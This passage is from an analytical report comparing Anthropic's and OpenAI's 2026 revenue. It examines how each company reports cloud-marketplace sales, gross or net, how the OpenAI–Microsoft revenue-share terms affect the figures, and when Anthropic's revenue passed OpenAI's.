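Rao's "to date" was still a poor description. The estimate above puts sales in January and February at about $2.4 billion, and by 9 March the true total was probably around $8 billion. The critics were right that the sworn figure did not fit the announcements, but the sworn figure was the one that was out of date. Zitron's sum of $6.66 billion, derived from the supposedly inflated announcements, was slightly low, since adding those two months to the filed revenue for 2025 gives about $7 billion.

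Zitron returned to the subject on 21 May, four days after The Information published its count. The Wall Street Journal had reported Anthropic's revenue as $4.8 billion for the first quarter and a projected $10.9 billion for the second. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, Zitron (2026) calculated that the company's announcements, including the $30 billion figure from April, implied $5.25 billion for the first quarter. Zitron acknowledged that the choice of dates might explain the difference, and it does explain much of it. For example, the calculation used the 12 February figure for all of January, although that figure was based on 28 days of sales starting in mid-January, and sales were rising fast.

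Zitron could not reconcile this with Rao's statement. If Anthropic had earned only a little over $5 billion in its entire history, more than 90% of that must have come in a single quarter. Zitron suspected that the company was inflating its revenue, perhaps by counting customers' prepayments before it had supplied the tokens.

Willison answered this kind of doubt on 29 May, the day after Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion and its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion. Willison argued that lying to investors who had just put in that much money would be securities fraud, and that Anthropic was even less likely to try it because an S-1 filing would soon reveal the real numbers.

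The filing supports Willison on the facts. First-quarter revenue was within 2% of the leaked figure, and second-quarter revenue was 6% above the projection. If early booking of prepayments had inflated the leaked numbers, revenue under standard accounting rules should have been lower. But the appeal to fraud law was a weaker argument than the prediction about the S-1. Companies do sometimes lie to investors, and they can also leave a false impression with a true figure. An annualized figure can easily do this when a reader mistakes it for a year's sales.

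In *Exit Liquidity* (2026), published two days after the S-1, Zitron still accuses Anthropic of intentionally misleading investors, but the complaint there is about the timing of the share offering and more than $430 billion in commitments that the company cannot cancel.

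## Anthropic's sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from sales on which a cloud company takes a cut, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). These sales go through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell other companies' software and models to their own customers. The larger their cut, the more the $80 billion total overstates what Anthropic keeps.

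### A $100 sale

When a business buys Claude tokens through Bedrock, the Amazon service that offers models from several developers, Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service, while Amazon bills the customer and collects the money. This description comes from a confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters obtained in September 2026, a month before the public filing. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* and 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026) relay Reuters' findings in Chinese.

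Reuters calculated that the cloud companies took about 16 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's sales through them in 2025. Anthropic uses gross reporting, which counts the full price the customer pays as revenue and records the partner's cut as an expense. On a $100 sale, it books $100 of revenue and a $16 expense under "sales, marketing and partnerships". Net reporting counts only what the company keeps after the partner's cut, so Anthropic would book $84 of revenue and no expense for the cut.

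Both methods leave Anthropic with $84 to cover its other costs, so its profit in dollars is the same, but its profit margin differs. A $10 profit on the sale would be a margin of 10% under gross reporting and almost 12% under net reporting.

Amazon's cut of each sale depends on the cost of the computing behind it. Parekh's *AI: Amazon-Anthropic relationship evolving* quotes The Information's account that Anthropic pays Amazon for the computing and then gives it half of what is left, the gross profit. If the computing for a $100 sale cost $68, Amazon's cut would be $16, half of the remaining $32. If the computing cost fell to $30, the cut would rise to $35.

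On those terms, Anthropic makes half as much gross profit on a sale through Amazon as on a direct sale with the same computing cost. If a $100 sale required $30 of computing, Anthropic would keep $70 from a direct sale and $35 from a sale through Bedrock. Under gross reporting, each sale adds $100 to revenue.

Anthropic presents the arrangement as an advantage. The cloud companies have large sales forces and customers who already use their services, and Anthropic told investors that no single organization could easily match that reach.

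The cloud companies also collect a growing share of what customers owe Anthropic. Customers owed it $909 million at the end of 2025, and 金融界 reports that third parties were to collect 60% of that, up from 42% a year earlier. This is higher than the marketplaces' share of sales, perhaps because many direct customers pay by card and leave no unpaid bill. Anthropic warned that disputes or delays in collection could hurt its cash flow, even though it has contracts directly with the customers.

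### Principal and agent

American companies must follow ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue from customers, rather than choose the method that gives the larger number. Under the standard, a company must determine whether it is the principal or an agent in each type of sale. The principal controls the product before it reaches the customer and reports the full price, while an agent arranges the sale and reports only its fee.

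When a hotel sells a $100 room through a booking website that takes a $15 commission, the hotel reports $100 in revenue because it controls the room, and it treats the commission as a selling cost. The website reports $15. When a furniture shop buys a lamp for $60 and sells it for $100, the shop reports $100 because it owns the lamp before the customer does. The manufacturer reports the $60 it received from the shop.

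Anthropic says it sells Claude to customers through Amazon, as a hotel sells rooms through a booking website. Amazon could instead be seen as a reseller that buys access to Claude and sells it as part of its own service. Amazon would then be Anthropic's customer, and Anthropic's revenue would be whatever Amazon paid for the model.

Control, under the standard, means being able to direct the use of a good or service and obtain most of its remaining benefits. That is easy to see with a lamp but harder with tokens, which do not exist until a customer sends a request and the model answers it. Accountants therefore look at three indicators:

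- which company is mainly responsible for delivering what the customer bought
- which company bears the risk of buying or producing something that does not sell
- which company can set the price

None of the three indicators is decisive, and a company does not need to meet all of them. Collecting the customer's money is not one of them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the American accounting rules, dropped the risk of customers not paying as an indicator in 2016. Amazon's role in billing is therefore little help in determining whether it is the principal.

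Anthropic has a good case on all three. It sets the price and takes responsibility for the service. It also pays for the computing that serves partners' customers, according to the S-1 passages in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026). If a customer's requests cost more to answer than expected, Anthropic bears at least part of the extra cost. It has no stock of unsold tokens, but it takes a similar risk by promising cloud companies minimum payments for computing capacity whether or not it uses that capacity.

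There is also a case for treating Amazon as the seller. The customer uses Amazon's service, the model runs on Amazon's machines, and Amazon sends the bill. If Amazon takes half of the gross profit, it also shares the risk that a sale will be less profitable than expected, unlike a booking website on a fixed commission. An accountant would need the contracts to weigh these points, and the terms could differ between Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

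Lucas Ward, who runs the financial verification company Oath, described accounting to Axios as "more of an art than a science". Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts with customers and the argument each makes to the Securities and Exchange Commission. McKenna puts particular weight on which company controls the client relationship and is ultimately responsible for delivery.

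OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about its sales through Microsoft and treats Microsoft as the main provider, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, considers both positions defensible.

Patience expected the public S-1 to settle how Anthropic would classify these sales, and thought the gap between Anthropic's run rate and its audited revenue might become the most discussed number in the document. The gap did not appear, because the S-1 also reports marketplace sales gross, as Collins found in *Anthropic, First Read* (2026). The Commission's staff normally publish their correspondence with a company some time after reviewing its filing, and those letters should show how hard the staff pressed Anthropic on the classification.

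### How much the cloud companies keep

Marketplaces grew from a small part of Anthropic's business to almost half of it in two years. The table combines Rijo's figures for annual revenue with the marketplace shares Reuters found for 2023 to 2025. The 2026 share comes from the S-1, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Most of the dollar amounts for marketplace sales, and the fees for 2024 and 2026, are estimates based on these and other published figures.

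| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $41 million | $386 million | $4.585 billion | $16.286 billion |
| Share sold through marketplaces | 11% | 32% | 47% | 48% |
| Marketplace sales | $4.5 million | $124 million | $2.16 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Partner fees | not available | $1.3 million to $10 million | $351 million | $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion |
| Fees per dollar of marketplace sales | not available | 1 to 8 cents | 16 cents | about 35 cents |

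The shares for 2023 to 2025 cover Amazon and Google. The 2026 figure also includes Microsoft, which signed a cloud agreement with Anthropic in November 2025. The share rose by only one percentage point even with a third seller, so direct sales were growing almost as fast as marketplace sales.

The estimate for 2024 is uncertain. Anthropic states that its fees to channel partners rose by $341 million in 2025, which would imply about $10 million for 2024 if Reuters was measuring the same expense. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* gives The Information's figure for 2024 as $1.3 million. Both amounts are so small that gross reporting made little difference that year.

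Citing the S-1, Haranas reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Anthropic spent $120 million on all sales, marketing and partnerships in the earlier period, so its fees for the first half of 2026 must have been between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion. That is roughly 35 cents per dollar of its $7.8 billion in marketplace sales, more than double the 2025 rate.

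This calculation assumes that nearly all of the fees went to the cloud companies. Haranas, who writes for CRN, a trade publication for technology resellers, uses "channel partners" more broadly to include consultancies that help businesses install Claude, so some of the $2.7 billion may have gone to them. But the fund Anthropic set up in March for training and marketing with such firms started at $100 million for the year, and subtracting all of it would lower the estimate by little more than a cent per dollar. The assumption also fits 2025, when the $351 million that Reuters attributed to the cloud companies was close to the $341 million increase in fees to all channel partners.

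Cheaper computing could explain much of the increase. Under a contract that gives Amazon half of the gross profit, its cut rises when Claude becomes cheaper to run. According to Rijo, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. Those totals may include more than the cost of answering customers' requests.

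An equal split of gross profit may not fully explain the partners' average cut of 35 cents per dollar of sales, which would imply a gross margin of about 70%. Patience put Anthropic's gross margin at roughly 50% in June, citing internal projections shown to investors, and half of that would be only 25 cents. Either marketplace sales were more profitable than those projections suggested, or some partners had better terms than an equal split. Anthropic lists its partner terms and the cost of delivering its service among the reasons this expense may change as a share of revenue.

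Anthropic does not seem to have expected fees this large. It had projected that cloud providers would receive $1.9 billion in all of 2026, according to The Information's report in Parekh's newsletter. Fees passed that amount within six months, partly because sales grew far faster than planned.

### The effect on revenue

In 2025, marketplaces handled 47% of Anthropic's revenue and kept about 16% of what they sold. Reporting revenue net of that share, rather than gross, would therefore have reduced the year's total by about 7.5%, or a little under $350 million. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios a similar estimate of 6% to 10%.

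The same calculation for the first half of 2026 gives about 17%. Subtracting the fees from $16.286 billion leaves roughly $13.5 billion. Axios published its range when Anthropic's annualized revenue was already around $65 billion, so its source may have used older accounts. Axios calculated that Anthropic would still be $19 billion to $21 billion ahead of OpenAI under net reporting. With a 17% reduction, the lead would be about $14 billion, before any adjustment to OpenAI's revenue.

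Gross reporting also makes Anthropic's growth look slightly faster, because the partners' cut has been rising. Reported revenue in the first half of 2026 was 4.8 times that of the second half of 2025. After partner fees are deducted, it was 4.2 to 4.4 times. These figures support Patience's view that the company's growth is exceptional by either method.

### OpenAI's complaint

OpenAI began attacking Anthropic's accounting within days of Anthropic announcing higher annualized revenue than OpenAI's. In an internal memo that The Verge obtained in April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, claimed that Anthropic's accounting for its deals with Amazon and Google inflated that figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors* puts the alleged overstatement at $8 billion out of $30 billion. Without it, Anthropic's figure would have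 been $22 billion, less than the $24 billion OpenAI had just reported.

In June, Reuters reported that OpenAI had made much the same complaint to investors and employees. The Chinese summaries of that report give the amount only as "billions" of dollars, so Dresser's $8 billion is the most specific figure.

Anthropic answered that it was following established accounting practice. According to the training company Enterprise DNA, it told CNBC that it was the principal in these transactions and that its cloud partners were distribution channels, not resellers. It gave Reuters much the same explanation in June.

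Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so each had an interest in which method investors accepted. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* says that private companies disclose so little about their annualized revenue that competitors can easily attack the figures. Dresser claimed that OpenAI's measures were closer to what the market would demand of a public company, but Morningstar did not think they met that standard either.

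Anthropic has the stronger accounting argument. Its reported role fits the definition of a principal fairly well, and it used the same method in annual accounts that an auditor had to examine. Calling the revenue overstated implies that net reporting is correct, but ASC 606 does not require net reporting when the seller is the principal.

OpenAI was right that the method adds billions, but Dresser's estimate of an $8 billion overstatement looks too high for April. If 48% of the $30 billion came through marketplaces, those sales were worth $14.4 billion a year. The partners would have had to keep 56% of that for the estimate to be right. At the average rate for the first half of 2026, they would have kept about $5 billion. At the 2025 rate, which was probably the best information available outside Anthropic, they would have kept $2.3 billion.

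Deducting some of the computing costs as well as the partner's cut would give a number closer to Dresser's. This removes much more than a commission, and Anthropic would have to pay for computing on its direct sales too. The deduction might be reasonable if Amazon were the principal and Anthropic only licensed a model to it.

Anthropic grew so quickly that $8 billion soon became a fair estimate. By the end of May, its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, and a 17% reduction would have been almost exactly $8 billion.

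### Anthropic's share of the May total

Anthropic accounts for about $40 billion, or half, of the $80 billion in Efrati and Palazzolo's analysis. The next table shows how much of that would remain under net reporting, using each source's estimate of the partners' cut.

| Basis for the estimate | Reduction | Anthropic's annualized revenue after partner fees |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters' figures for 2025 | 7.5% | $37 billion |
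| S-1 figures for January to June 2026 | about 17% | about $33 billion |
| Dresser's memo | 27% | about $29 billion |

The rate in the middle row is probably the best guide, because about 71% of the revenue used to calculate it dates from April to June, the quarter in which the analysis appeared. The 2025 rate is too old, and the rate in the April memo is higher than the filed accounts support.

On that basis, gross reporting added nearly $7 billion to Anthropic's revenue in the May count. That is large compared with the $8.8 billion that all 32 smaller startups were earning together, but removing it alone would lower Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share only from 89% to about 88%.

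Deducting partner fees matters more for the ranking of the two leaders. Anthropic's $33 billion would still be slightly above the roughly $31 billion that the analysis implies for OpenAI, but Dresser's rate would put Anthropic behind. The lead under the middle estimate is so small that the rounding in "about half" could reverse it. If the analysis used the $47 billion that Anthropic announced later in May, Anthropic would have about $39 billion after partner fees, a much clearer lead.

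## OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and the shares on a common basis

OpenAI's figure in the May count, roughly $31 billion, is harder to adjust than Anthropic's because OpenAI and Microsoft have paid each other. OpenAI owes Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, so it reports more than it keeps. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to its Azure cloud customers, and OpenAI counts little or none of that money. This treatment of Azure sales makes OpenAI look smaller next to Anthropic, which counts the full price of similar sales.

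### What each company books on a $100 sale

When a customer pays OpenAI $100 for ChatGPT, OpenAI records $100 of revenue and owes Microsoft $20. It owes the same on $100 of tokens that it sells directly to a software maker. These terms come from an article in The Verge, quoted in Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*. The article also describes how Microsoft paid OpenAI $20 for every $100 of OpenAI's models that it sold through Azure. Those payments ended in April 2026.

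| Sale of $100 | Revenue the model developer records | What it keeps after the partner's cut |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sold by OpenAI | $100 | $80 |
| OpenAI's models, sold by Microsoft until April 2026 | $20 | $20 |
| OpenAI's models, sold by Microsoft since then | $0 | $0 |
| Claude, sold through a cloud marketplace | $100 | about $65 |

The last row uses the average partner cut that Anthropic's S-1 implies for the first half of 2026. Before April, a $100 sale of Claude through Amazon added five times as much to Anthropic's revenue as a $100 sale through Azure added to OpenAI's. However, Anthropic kept only about three times as much money from the sale as OpenAI did.

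OpenAI can now also sell through other clouds. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report on the Utah news site KSL, says that OpenAI counts none of the revenue from sales through Amazon and Google. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, and Mills write that OpenAI records its own share of partner sales. Their version is more likely, because OpenAI would have little reason to leave out money that Amazon pays it.

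### What OpenAI and Microsoft agreed

Under the version of the Microsoft agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, the revenue share was to last until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. OpenAI also got longer to make the payments. Azure kept its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software makers, with some exceptions such as national security customers.

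Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published identical lists of new terms on 27 April, three weeks before The Information's analysis. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "at the same percentage but subject to a total cap", regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. OpenAI could now offer all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, but it was no longer exclusive.

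Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft stated the revenue share percentage or the cap. A source told CNBC that the rate was still 20% (Quartz, 2026). The Information reported that the cap is $38 billion, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*.

These terms largely settle the disagreement between summaries of the May article. The 20% rate still applied in May, as Hwang wrote, and MediaPost was right to mention a cap. OpenAI would keep paying until the end of 2030 or its payments reached that cap.

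OpenAI will probably reach the cap first. At 20%, its payments reach $38 billion after $190 billion in revenue, which would take less than four years at $50 billion a year. Business Chief reports an estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. That implies OpenAI would have paid $135 billion without the cap, on revenue of about $675 billion. The capped payments would be less than 6% of that revenue. Deducting 20% is therefore reasonable for May 2026 but would be too much for a long-range valuation of OpenAI.

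### How much money moved

Citing leaked documents, Zitron reported that Microsoft received $493.8 million from OpenAI under the revenue share in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first nine months of 2025. Both companies declined to comment on the documents to the Financial Times.

Zitron estimated OpenAI's revenue by dividing these payments by 20%. The $454.7 million for the first half of 2025 implied revenue of about $2.3 billion, well below the $4.3 billion The Information had reported. Zitron noted that the documents might omit money moving from Microsoft to OpenAI.

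That seems to be the explanation. According to The Decoder, TechCrunch found that Microsoft was sending OpenAI about 20% of its revenue from Bing and Azure OpenAI. The leaked amounts were what Microsoft had left after subtracting those payments.

If so, the gap in Zitron's calculation gives a rough measure of Microsoft's sales. A fifth of $4.3 billion is $860 million, about $405 million more than Microsoft received net. At a 20% rate, that difference implies that Microsoft earned about $2 billion from Azure OpenAI and Bing in those six months. Counting all of that as OpenAI's revenue, instead of a fifth of it, would have raised OpenAI's total from $4.3 billion to $5.9 billion, a 38% increase. The same calculation for 2024, with reported revenue of $3.7 billion, gives an increase of 27%.

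Both percentages are probably too high, because Bing is Microsoft's own product and Anthropic's method would not count Bing's advertising sales as OpenAI's revenue. The leaked payments and the reported revenue also come from different sources and may not cover exactly the same things. Even so, the figures suggest that OpenAI's net reporting already left out substantial sales in 2025.

Microsoft does not report the revenue share separately from its other dealings with OpenAI. The Polish technology site CentrumXP reports that Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the financial year to June 2026, including both the revenue share and payments for cloud services. OpenAI's revenue over those twelve months was about $21 billion. That estimate adds revenue for the second half of 2025, based on the audited full-year total of $13 billion reported by Tolomia (2026) in *OpenAI's leaked financials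 reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, to the reported $5.7 billion and $6.7 billion for the next two quarters. A 20% share would be about $4.2 billion, so most of the $24.1 billion must have paid for cloud services.

### The $70 billion and the $50 billion

Two very different figures for OpenAI's September 2026 revenue appeared nine days apart. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. Sales to businesses had more than doubled, and consumer revenue had grown by more in the quarter than in all of 2025. By that figure, OpenAI would have been almost level with Anthropic, which had about $71 billion at the end of the month.

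On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. Technology shares fell that day. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, fell 8%.

Wheatley's source said the higher figure, $68 billion in that account, included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's. Mills's sources likewise described an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue because investors wanted a like-for-like number. The lower figure, $50 billion, was net only with respect to partner sales. It apparently still included the fifth that OpenAI owes Microsoft, so OpenAI was keeping closer to $40 billion.

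The origin of the $70 billion figure is less clear. Reuters' source said OpenAI had indicated it to investors at a separate event. *OpenAI expects a $70bn revenue run rate by year-end, Bloomberg reports* (Dina, 2026) collects three accounts that differ from this. The Financial Times attributed the figure to OpenAI's investors, and a source told CNN that it had not come from the company. The Information traced it to a single investor, who estimated it after OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that annualized revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. OpenAI did not dispute the earlier reports, according to The Information.

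That last account raises the possibility that nobody added up OpenAI's partner sales in September. In mid-August, Bloomberg and The Information had reported annualized revenue of more than $40 billion, and adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion, which is close to the investor's $70 billion. This calculation would have been wrong for two reasons. Some of the 70% growth had already happened by mid-August, and a person with knowledge of the $40 billion told The Information that it included revenue from Azure sales, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. No source has confirmed that the investor calculated the figure this way, but the match is close enough to make the $70 billion a doubtful measure of gross revenue.

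OpenAI's investor document supports a lower starting point. 鲍, in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, reports that the document put annualized revenue at about $30 billion at the end of July. Wheatley reports 77% growth for the quarter, which implies about $28 billion at the end of June. 鲍 describes the 77% as growth from a year earlier, but that cannot be right, because You and Bye put OpenAI at $13 billion in August 2025, and almost $50 billion is nearly four times that.

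A real gap of $20 billion between gross and net revenue would still be plausible. Because Microsoft no longer paid OpenAI a share of its sales, the gap would mean that partners were selling about $20 billion of OpenAI's models a year, or a little more if other clouds paid OpenAI something. That is five times the rate the leaked documents imply for early 2025, but OpenAI's own revenue had grown almost sixfold since then. Partners would have handled 29% of OpenAI's gross sales, compared with 48% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026.

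On 9 October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected annualized revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, mostly because of growth in sales to businesses. The $70 billion figure had just turned out to be too high for September.

Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) quotes Dresser's April complaint that Anthropic used accounting methods to make its "revenue look bigger than it is". The episode also weakened that complaint, because less than six months later a figure meant to follow Anthropic's method made OpenAI's revenue look 40% bigger.

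### The May shares on four other bases

The table below shows the revenue that the May article implies for each company, followed by several recalculations. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| Basis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other 32 | Total | Leaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As counted in May | 40 | 31 | 8.8 | 80 | 89% |
| After revenue shares, Anthropic's fees at 6% to 10% | 36 to 37.6 | 24.8 | 8.8 | 69.6 to 71.2 | about 87.5% |
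| After revenue shares, Anthropic's fees at 17% | 33.2 | 24.8 | 8.8 | 66.8 | 87% |
| Net reporting for both | 33.2 | 31 | 8.8 | 73 | 88% |
| Gross reporting for both (illustration) | 40 | 43.4 | 8.8 | 92.2 | 90% |

The second row uses the range that a person familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios and deducts Microsoft's 20% from OpenAI's revenue. The third replaces that range with the rate implied by Anthropic's S-1, which is probably more accurate for May. These rows compare what each company kept after revenue sharing but before computing, staff and other costs.

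Net reporting changes Anthropic's revenue but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI already reports partner sales net. If OpenAI sold a $100 ChatGPT subscription itself, it would still record the full $100, even though it owed Microsoft $20. Microsoft did not make that sale, so the payment is more like a royalty than a sales commission.

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share stays between 87% and 90% throughout because they earned eight times as much as all the other startups together. Even if partners took half of the two companies' revenue and nothing from the smaller startups, the two would still have 80%.

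The leaders' share after the deductions is probably slightly too low, because the other 32 companies' revenue is left at $8.8 billion. Some of those startups may also sell through cloud marketplaces or owe money to partners, and deducting those payments would lower their total. There are no public figures for making that adjustment.

### Whether OpenAI would have ranked first

If both companies reported gross revenue, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by $43.4 billion to $40 billion. The $43.4 billion is only an illustration, calculated by multiplying OpenAI's $31 billion by 1.4, the ratio of $70 billion to $50 billion in September. OpenAI would match or pass Anthropic only if the ratio in May was at least 1.29, and there are several reasons to think it was below 1.4.

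Sales through partners had probably grown faster than the rest of OpenAI's business by September. OpenAI could not offer its full range through Amazon and other clouds until late April, so it had little time to build those sales before the May count. Its business revenue also grew by 107% in the third quarter, compared with 77% for the whole company, and businesses are the main buyers of models through the cloud. If partner sales grew by 107% too, the ratio at the end of June was about 1.34. OpenAI would then have had $41.6 billion in May and would still have been narrowly ahead.

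The end of Microsoft's payments also raises the ratio of gross sales to reported revenue. Suppose OpenAI earned $100 from its own sales and Microsoft sold another $40 of OpenAI's models. Under the new terms, OpenAI would report $100 of the $140 gross total, a ratio of 1.4. Under the old terms, it would have reported $108, including $8 from Microsoft, a ratio of 1.3. Applying the 1.3 ratio to $31 billion gives about $40 billion, the same as Anthropic.

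The terms reflected in the May figure are uncertain. When OpenAI announced $10 billion in annual recurring revenue in June 2025, it told CNBC that this excluded licensing revenue and large one-off deals. Sacra says OpenAI generally makes the same exclusions. But the $40 billion reported in August 2026, months after the payments stopped, included revenue from Azure sales. The Information's database may have contained a similar mixture in May.

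OpenAI's reported revenue for the quarter suggests that $31 billion was too high in any case. Reuters puts it at $6.7 billion for April to June, or $26.8 billion at an annual rate. As with Anthropic's quarterly figures, this should be close to the pace in May, the middle month. It also fits the $28 billion implied for the end of June much better than $31 billion does. Multiplying $26.8 billion by 1.4 gives $37.5 billion, which is less than Anthropic's $40 billion.

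Anthropic's lead is wider if the May estimate is replaced with its filed revenue for the same quarter, which was $46.2 billion at an annual rate. To match that under gross reporting, OpenAI would have needed partner sales equal to about 72% of its own revenue, compared with 40% in the September figures. Under net reporting, with 17% deducted for partner fees, Anthropic would have had about $38 billion, compared with OpenAI's $26.8 billion.

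Anthropic was therefore probably ahead in May under any consistent method. The May article's figures are too rough to establish this, because a plausible change in OpenAI's accounting would reverse the order. The quarterly revenue figures are much stronger evidence, although OpenAI's have not appeared in public accounts.

### Which May findings depend on the accounting

The $80 billion total depends heavily on how Anthropic and OpenAI count partner sales. On the same underlying sales, the 34 companies' total is $66.8 billion after deducting the two leaders' revenue shares, or $92.2 billion if both count partner sales in full.

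The growth rate is less sensitive to the accounting method. Six months before the May count, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of $31.9 billion, perhaps $9 billion of it Anthropic's. Taking 7.5% off Anthropic's revenue and 20% off OpenAI's leaves about $26.6 billion, or $32.4 billion with the other startups included. On that basis, the total grew by 106% to $66.8 billion in May, close to the 112% that The Information reported. Under gross reporting, with OpenAI's revenue multiplied by 1.4 at both dates, the total grew by 97%.

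The leaders' share rises in both versions. After revenue shares, it rises 4.7 points, from 82% to 87%, slightly more than the reported 4.5 points. Under gross reporting, it rises 2.9 points, from about 87.6% to 90.5%. In that case, the earlier count would have missed much of OpenAI's business at a time when OpenAI was by far the larger of the two, so the leaders would have started with a higher share and had less room to gain.

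## How Anthropic passed OpenAI

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than twice Anthropic's. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, recalls a December 2025 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that passing OpenAI within a year was perhaps the most likely outcome. About four months later, in early April 2026, Anthropic announced a higher figure than OpenAI's, and OpenAI has not announced a higher one since.

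### Annualized revenue since early 2025

The table uses each company's own accounting, and a dash marks a gap in the series.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | – |
| May to June 2025 | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | $13 billion |
| End of December 2025 | about $9 billion | $21.4 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | – |
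| End of February 2026 | $19 billion | $25 billion |
| Around the start of April 2026 | over $30 billion | $24 billion |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | about $30 billion |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | about $30 billion |
| Mid-August 2026 | – | over $40 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion | – |
| End of November 2026 | – | about $50 billion |

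Most of Anthropic's figures come from the company. Anthropic (2025) gave the first and third when it announced a funding round, and Willison (2026) quotes its later announcements for December, 12 February, April and May. Willison's list omits the $19 billion figure, which became public in early March, so that figure is less well documented, but it agrees with the revenue Anthropic later filed for the quarter. Bloomberg reported the July figure from a leak, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The October figure is in an amendment to the S-1, from which Ehsan calculated the September figure.

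Most of OpenAI's figures are leaks. The clearest exception is the $24 billion, which is based on a monthly figure the company announced. The $13 billion for August 2025 is from You and Bye, and unnamed people gave Muppidi the figures for December and February.

Much of OpenAI's apparent jump between the end of July and mid-August probably comes from accounting, since the higher figure included Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report of that figure, warned that OpenAI and Anthropic might calculate their figures differently.

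### When the lead changed

If Anthropic grew evenly between the end of February and 6 April, it passed OpenAI's $24 billion to $25 billion around 20 March. The date is uncertain because of partner sales. Adding 40% to OpenAI's revenue for sales that it leaves out would move the date to late April. Albergotti may therefore have been right when he argued in early April that Anthropic had not yet caught up, but even then Anthropic would have passed OpenAI within weeks.

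The change appeared later in booked revenue. On 18 August, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's quarterly sales had exceeded OpenAI's for the first time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). OpenAI had told investors that its revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion. That implies first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion, matching the figure two people gave The Information in the spring.

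Anthropic's revenue was nearly $1 billion below OpenAI's in the first quarter and almost $5 billion above it in the second, when it reached $11.6 billion. Anthropic had probably passed OpenAI in annualized revenue about five months before this news came out. Quarterly revenue can't be totaled until the quarter ends, and OpenAI's total took another seven weeks to leak.

OpenAI's lead lasted longest when measured by revenue over twelve months. In the twelve months to June 2026, OpenAI took in about $21 billion, while Anthropic's filed figures add up to $19.7 billion. Anthropic passed OpenAI on this measure in the third quarter, with about $35 billion in the twelve months to September, compared with about $28 billion for OpenAI.

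OpenAI's third quarter was its best so far. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that revenue grew nearly 50%. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), also gave a total of $10 billion, nearly three times the revenue of a year earlier. Anthropic booked about $17 billion. OpenAI grew slightly faster in percentage terms, but Anthropic added $5.4 billion while OpenAI added $3.3 billion, so the gap in dollars widened.

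The $10 billion also allows a rough check on OpenAI's annualized figures. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company told investors it ended September at roughly $50 billion. If sales ran at $30 billion a year in July and $50 billion in September, growing by the same percentage each month, August would be at about $39 billion and the three months would add up to $9.9 billion. The leaked figures are therefore at least consistent with each other, and the lower figure for July looks sound.

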